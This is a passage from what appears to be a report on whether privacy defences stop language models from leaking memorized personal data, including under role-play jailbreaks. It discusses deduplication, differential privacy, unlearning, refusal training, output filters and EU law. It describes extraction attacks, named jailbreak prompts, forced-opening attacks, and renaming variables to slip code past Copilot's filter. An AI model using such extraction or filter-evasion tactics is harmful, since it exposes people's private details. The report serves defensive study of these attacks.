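A jailbreak might also change how well a model recalls memorized data. Since 2025, researchers have used the term "jailbreak tax" for the loss of accuracy or ability that a jailbreak can cause. If role-play causes a large loss, an attacker could get more answers but fewer correct ones from the same memorized data.

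Zhu and colleagues tested jailbroken Claude models, and Arditi and colleagues experimented with the refusal direction. Both studies suggest that the loss of factual knowledge from jailbreaking can be small. Neither study tested private details, which a model may have seen only a few times and may recall less reliably.

Role-play can lower the share of correct answers without making the model's recall worse. Suppose a model is asked a plain question about each of 100 people, answers for only 20, and gets 15 right, or 75%. Under role-play it answers for 90 and gets 30 right, or 33%. If those 30 include the original 15, its recall has not become worse. The share fell because the model also answered about people whose details it is less likely to know. If it now gets only 9 of the original 15 right, the persona may have damaged its recall, although the researcher would need to repeat the questions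 to rule out random variation.

This may be why ChatGPT answered less accurately in Li and colleagues' staged conversation than under ordinary role-play, but their totals do not show whether it was right about the same people in both.

A jailbreak tax would also make memorization harder to detect. If a persona makes the model less likely to recall a real address but no worse at building addresses from names, scores for real employees fall while scores for invented ones stay high. A matched comparison under role-play could then miss memorization that it would detect with a plainer prompt that the model did not refuse.

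## Which defences remove the risk, and which only hide it?

A role-play prompt can only extract what a model has memorized. Cleaning the training data and training with differential privacy can reduce how much sensitive data the model memorizes, though neither prevents it completely. Refusal training and output filters try to stop the model from giving out what it has memorized, but they leave the data in the weights, where another prompt or further training may still expose it. Unlearning, which tries to delete data from a finished model, is harder to classify because it is difficult to verify that the data is gone.

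Most of the evidence comes from tests that use verbatim prefixes or requests for harmful content. Hardly any of it covers this report's main example, in which someone asks a chatbot in ordinary language for one person's phone number.

### Taking personal details out of the training data

If the invented choir notice never enters the training set, no persona can make the model recall Odile Marsh's number from it. Developers can use software to find names, addresses and phone numbers and replace them with labels such as PERSON, but finding them all is difficult.

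In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) used Microsoft Presidio, a popular open-source tool, to mask invented personal details in medical and legal conversations. Presidio detected email addresses fairly easily because they have a regular format, but it missed nearly half of the locations. It also masked some medication quantities because they looked like dates of birth.

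The masking made the models less useful. After training on the masked conversations, they sometimes put the labels in their answers, even when the prompt contained the real details. On tasks that required personal details, they gave usable answers in 64.3% of medical turns and 84.8% of legal turns. Models trained on the original conversations did so in 100% of turns in both fields.

Removing a detail also can't stop a model from guessing it. Furukawa and Oprea attacked a Qwen model trained on the unmasked medical conversations, starting with only a person's name. The correct email address was among their top 50 candidates for 15.85% of people, but the figure was already 7.88% before the model had seen the conversations. About half of the successes may therefore have been good guesses. (The attack used the model's token probabilities, so it was not an ordinary chat request.)

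A developer can go further and have a model rewrite each record without its distinctive details. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that such rewriting has no formal privacy guarantee.

### Removing repeated text

Models memorize repeated text more readily, so many developers delete duplicates before training. According to *Merlin* (2026), Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing exact repeats reduced verbatim memorization about tenfold.

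Near-copies are harder to deal with. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100-token sequences into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on them. They measured how well they could distinguish the inserted sequences from similar ones the model had not seen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.59 with one. Changing four tokens in each of the ten copies only lowered it to 0.87.

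Common deduplication software looks for exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, so a few well-placed changes are enough to evade it. Almost 30% of the repeated sequences that Shilov and colleagues found in the Pile also had a near-copy that differed by no more than four tokens. They measured traces of memorization rather than extraction, but their results suggest that exact deduplication protects less than it appears to. Some software looks for near-copies, but *FOLD* (2026) describes it as difficult to scale to very large collections that keep changing.

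Deduplication does not protect a notice that appears only once, and Barmina and colleagues found that models sometimes reproduce such passages too. *Hubble* (2025) studied models trained with deliberately inserted text. A password that appeared once was memorized better in a small training set than in a larger one, and models could forget sensitive text that they saw only early in training. These results suggest that developers could make memorization less likely, though not rule it out, by using more training data and placing the sensitive part early.

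### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Li and colleagues give the standard definition in their survey. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in at most one element. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbours and any set O of possible outcomes:

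Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for leaks beyond that limit.

Suppose D contains the choir notice once and D′ does not. A model trained on D′ could give Odile Marsh's number only by luck, say with a probability of 1 in 10,000 for a certain role-play prompt. If ε is 2, training on D can raise that probability to at most e² ≈ 7.4 in 10,000, plus δ.

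The same limit applies to a plain question, a persona or a prompt that nobody has thought of yet, because nothing an attacker does with the finished model can weaken the guarantee. This is a major advantage over refusal training and filters, which developers have to test against each kind of prompt separately.

The limit loosens quickly when a fact recurs. If the notice appears seven times, getting from D′ to D takes seven steps, and the factor grows from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Multiplying 1 in 10,000 by 1.2 million gives more than 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability at all. The same is true if seven different documents mention the number, which is quite likely for someone who organizes a choir. Deduplication would not help in that case, because the documents are not copies of each other.

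In practice, developers use a method called DP-SGD. At each training step, DP-SGD calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a set size (clipping), and adds random noise to the total.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested the two parts separately. They trained four small models on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They gave each model the text that came before an address or number and asked it to fill in the rest. The table combines three training runs per model, which makes 2,400 attempts. The accuracy columns show how often each model correctly judged whether one sentence follows from another, a test on which random guessing scores about 33%.

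| Model | Extracted, ordinary training | Extracted, clipping only | Extracted, DP-SGD (ε = 5) | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 831 | 364 | 0 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,096 | 691 | 0 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 175 | 218 | 0 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 129 | 109 | 0 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Clipping alone was unreliable, and for Gemma 3 it was slightly worse than no protection. With both clipping and noise, the researchers extracted nothing, even when they sampled ten replies for each detail.

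This is more protection than the guarantee provides. For a detail repeated 50 times, the factor would be e²⁵⁰, too large to offer any protection. One possible reason is that the noise kept the models from learning much, since all four became less accurate and VaultGemma did no better than guessing. Noor and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still succeed. They did not try role-play, although their prompts gave the models more of the original text than a persona would.

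A model trained with differential privacy may invent a fact instead of admitting that it lacks one. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-J to write Wikipedia articles and checked its claims against the originals. For articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims were supported after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training with ε = 16, and 31.6% with ε = 8. Human raters also found more unsupported claims from the private model. Someone who used role-play to ask such a model for Odile Marsh's phone number might therefore get an invented one. That would protect her, but a stranger could receive the calls.

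In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts. With the privacy parameter ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times in total in training. Strong privacy settings can evidently block harmless knowledge along with private details.

### What a developer's own test can miss

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the technical report, gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee counts each repeat of a sequence separately, and the same document could enter the training mixture up to seven times.

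Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, explain that with this protection, if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally provide it. They also report that VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On a trivia test it scored 11.24%, compared with 39.75% for a similar Gemma model without the protection.

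The Google team checked for memorization by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training data samples and comparing its output with the next 50. They detected no memorization in VaultGemma but some in every ordinary Gemma model.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi got a different result in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* by choosing harder cases. They used about 14,500 sequences that each appeared at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, and Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model with about twice as many weights, completed 10.9%. In one case VaultGemma correctly produced the second half of a long random-looking code, which it could not have produced by chance.

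The two results are compatible. Google sampled typical training text, most of which probably appears only once or a few times, and the guarantee did not cover text that recurs often. Diwan and colleagues did not test similar sequences that the model had never seen, so some of the 7.6% may be text the model could have predicted without training on it.

They also gave the model 200 short prompts, such as the start of a sentence about the phone number of someone with a common first name. Two replies contained details that matched a real person online. They acknowledge that this does not prove the model had memorized those details, because they could not search the training data.

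Google says in the VaultGemma report that it filtered "certain personal information" from the training data, but the report's memorization test does not count personal details separately. The test relies entirely on verbatim prefixes and includes no requests based on a name. This is reasonable for a base model, but for a chatbot, a result of zero would be weak evidence that training data could not be extracted. When given the prefixes of passages that Nasr and colleagues had already extracted from it by other means, ChatGPT failed to reproduce most of those passages.

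Differential privacy protects only the data from the training stage that used it. When Noor and colleagues trained VaultGemma further without differential privacy, it revealed 45.8% of the details that appeared 50 times in the new data. Fine-tuning with differential privacy also does not erase what a model memorized beforehand.

### Deleting data from a finished model

Suppose Odile Marsh asks for her number to be removed after the model has been trained. The most thorough response is to delete the notice and retrain the model from scratch, which is called exact unlearning. This is extremely expensive for a large model, so researchers have developed cheaper methods that adjust the existing weights.

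Even exact unlearning can have side effects. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that after researchers removed some people's email addresses and retrained the model, they could extract other people's addresses that they had not been able to extract before. Honouring one person's deletion request could therefore expose someone else, so a developer would have to test whether the model leaks the remaining records as well as the deleted ones.

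It is also unclear whether the methods that need less computation actually remove the data. Kassem and colleagues' results on a Llama 2 model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter give reason to doubt that the text was removed, but do not prove that it remained.

A convincing test would compare the altered model with one that never saw the data, giving both the same prefixes, plain questions and role-play prompts. It should also include further training on unrelated material. In studies by Asante and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, further training on other material made models output data that they had not been producing, although neither study tested unlearning.

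Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025), in *CTIGuardian*, add two practical objections to unlearning. It requires access to the weights, which customers of a commercial model do not have, and it can damage useful knowledge along with the sensitive data it targets.

### Training a model to refuse

Role-play jailbreaks target refusal training more directly than any other defence. Refusal training can work well against familiar prompts, but it only changes whether the model answers and leaves the memorized data in place. Experiments that restore refusals by editing a model's activations also leave that data in place.

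In October 2026, Pang and colleagues proposed safe-role training, which teaches a model to answer as a conscientious character and is meant to make refusal depend less on particular prompts. They compared it with training the same models on ordinary conversations and standard refusals.

The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers under two kinds of attack. The first uses "Do Anything Now" and similar prompts. In the second, the researchers write the opening of the model's reply so that the reply agrees to the request before the model generates anything.

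| Model | Jailbreak prompts, standard refusals | Jailbreak prompts, safe role | Forced opening, standard refusals | Forced opening, safe role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 30.1% | 13.7% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 3.9% | 1.5% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, base | 26.2% | 27.0% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruction-tuned | 51.3% | 55.3% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-tuned | 1.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

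Safe-role training has the clearest advantage over standard refusals in base models with a forced opening. This matters for role-play because Li and colleagues' staged conversation also attributed words of agreement to the model. Results are mixed for the instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what people use. Against the jailbreak prompts, safe-role training did worse than standard refusals in both cases.

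Safe-role training worked better than describing the character in the system prompt. For one model, the description reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 37.2% to 33.0%, while training reduced it to 18.8%.

After safe-role training, Llama also fully answered 54% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 30% with standard refusals.

The method's effect on legitimate role-play is unknown. Pang and colleagues tested safety, over-refusal, the stability of the character and general knowledge, but not whether the models could still play a villain in a story or a difficult customer in a training exercise. A model that keeps one polite character might play such roles less well. It is also unknown how well the method prevents data extraction, because the safety tests score whether an answer is unsafe, not whether it contains a real person's details.

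### Filtering what the model writes

A filter checks the model's output before the user sees it. The simplest kind blocks text that matches the training data. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built an efficient filter of this kind in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (2022) to test how much protection it could offer at best.

As the model writes, the filter blocks any token that would complete a ten-token run on a list taken from the training data, so the model has to use a different token. The list uses a compact format that never misses a listed run, though it occasionally blocks an unlisted one. For the 800-gigabyte Pile, a list of repeated runs took up only 1.6 gigabytes, and the filter did not noticeably harm the model's performance on other tasks.

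The filter blocked every exact match to text on its list and made the output much less similar to the training data. But memorized text still got through in altered form. The models misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", and then continued the original text. They did this without any instruction to avoid the filter, because once it ruled out the most probable token, the next most probable was often a trivial variation.

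Users could also cause the changes. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. With this option on, Copilot correctly stopped partway through a well-known function from the video game Quake. When Ippolito and colleagues gave the variables French names, Copilot completed the function in the same style and the filter let it through. Their request used no persona and made no attempt to argue the model out of its rules.

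Exact matching is even weaker for personal details. Suppose the list contains every ten-token run in the choir notice. If the model replies "Odile's number is 555-0142", no run matches because the sentence is new, but the number is correct. In the experiments, the list included only runs that appeared at least ten times, so it would have missed a notice that appeared once. A filter could instead block all phone numbers, but then the assistant could not give out the number of a local surgery.

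Guard models are meant to classify requests or replies by their meaning. Batan Arachchige and colleagues built one for companies that train models on confidential security reports. A second language model classifies each prompt as a direct, indirect, disguised or harmless request. It refuses the first three kinds and removes sensitive details from replies to the rest. One of the examples of a disguised request claims an academic purpose, so this is one of the few defences designed to account for cover stories.

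The researchers report a better balance between privacy and usefulness than with Presidio. The guard needs no retraining, but every request has to pass through another model, which may also make mistakes. Guard models often differ in what they classify as a disclosure, and a fictional scenario makes the classification harder.

As Furukawa and Oprea point out, defences of this kind restrict what the interface releases and leave the memorized data in place. They may be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers and monitors its use. They offer little protection once the weights are public, because anyone can run the model without the filter.

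### Why the difference matters in law

European data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. Whether this right extends to a model's weights depends on whether the model contains personal data.

In July 2024, the data protection authority in Hamburg argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data, because their weights represent relationships between pieces of words. On this view, keeping a model does not count as processing personal data, but developers must still follow the law when they collect training data, and people can object to what a chatbot tells others about them. Odile Marsh could demand that a company stop its chatbot from giving out her number, but not that it change the weights, so a reliable filter might satisfy her request.

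The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter position in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment must cover every method that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

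An output filter can help prevent extraction through queries, but it does little against someone who has the weights. The Board lists output filters among the measures that can help a developer justify using personal data on the basis of legitimate interests. This is separate from claiming that the model contains no personal data. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model is not anonymous, an authority may in serious cases order the developer to delete it.

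The Board also expects developers to show that they have tested their models against attacks, including attempts to make a model repeat its training data. The choice of test could therefore decide the legal outcome. VaultGemma looks anonymous when tested on typical documents but much less so when tested on documents repeated in its training data, although most repeated text is not personal.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a similar principle to the law. This principle could help some companies that use models built by others, but it seems less helpful when a chatbot gives a phone number with its owner's name, because the reply itself identifies the person.

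The Munich court in the GEMA case, by contrast, treated memorized lyrics as copies. The ruling concerns copyright and does not bind data protection authorities, but it rejects the kind of technical argument that Hamburg relied on. Developers still make that argument. In a footnote to the VaultGemma report, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues write that calling text memorized does not imply that the model "contains" a copy of it, only that the model can sometimes generate it. But under the Board's test, a model that can readily generate Odile Marsh's number from what it learned in training is not anonymous, however it stores the information.
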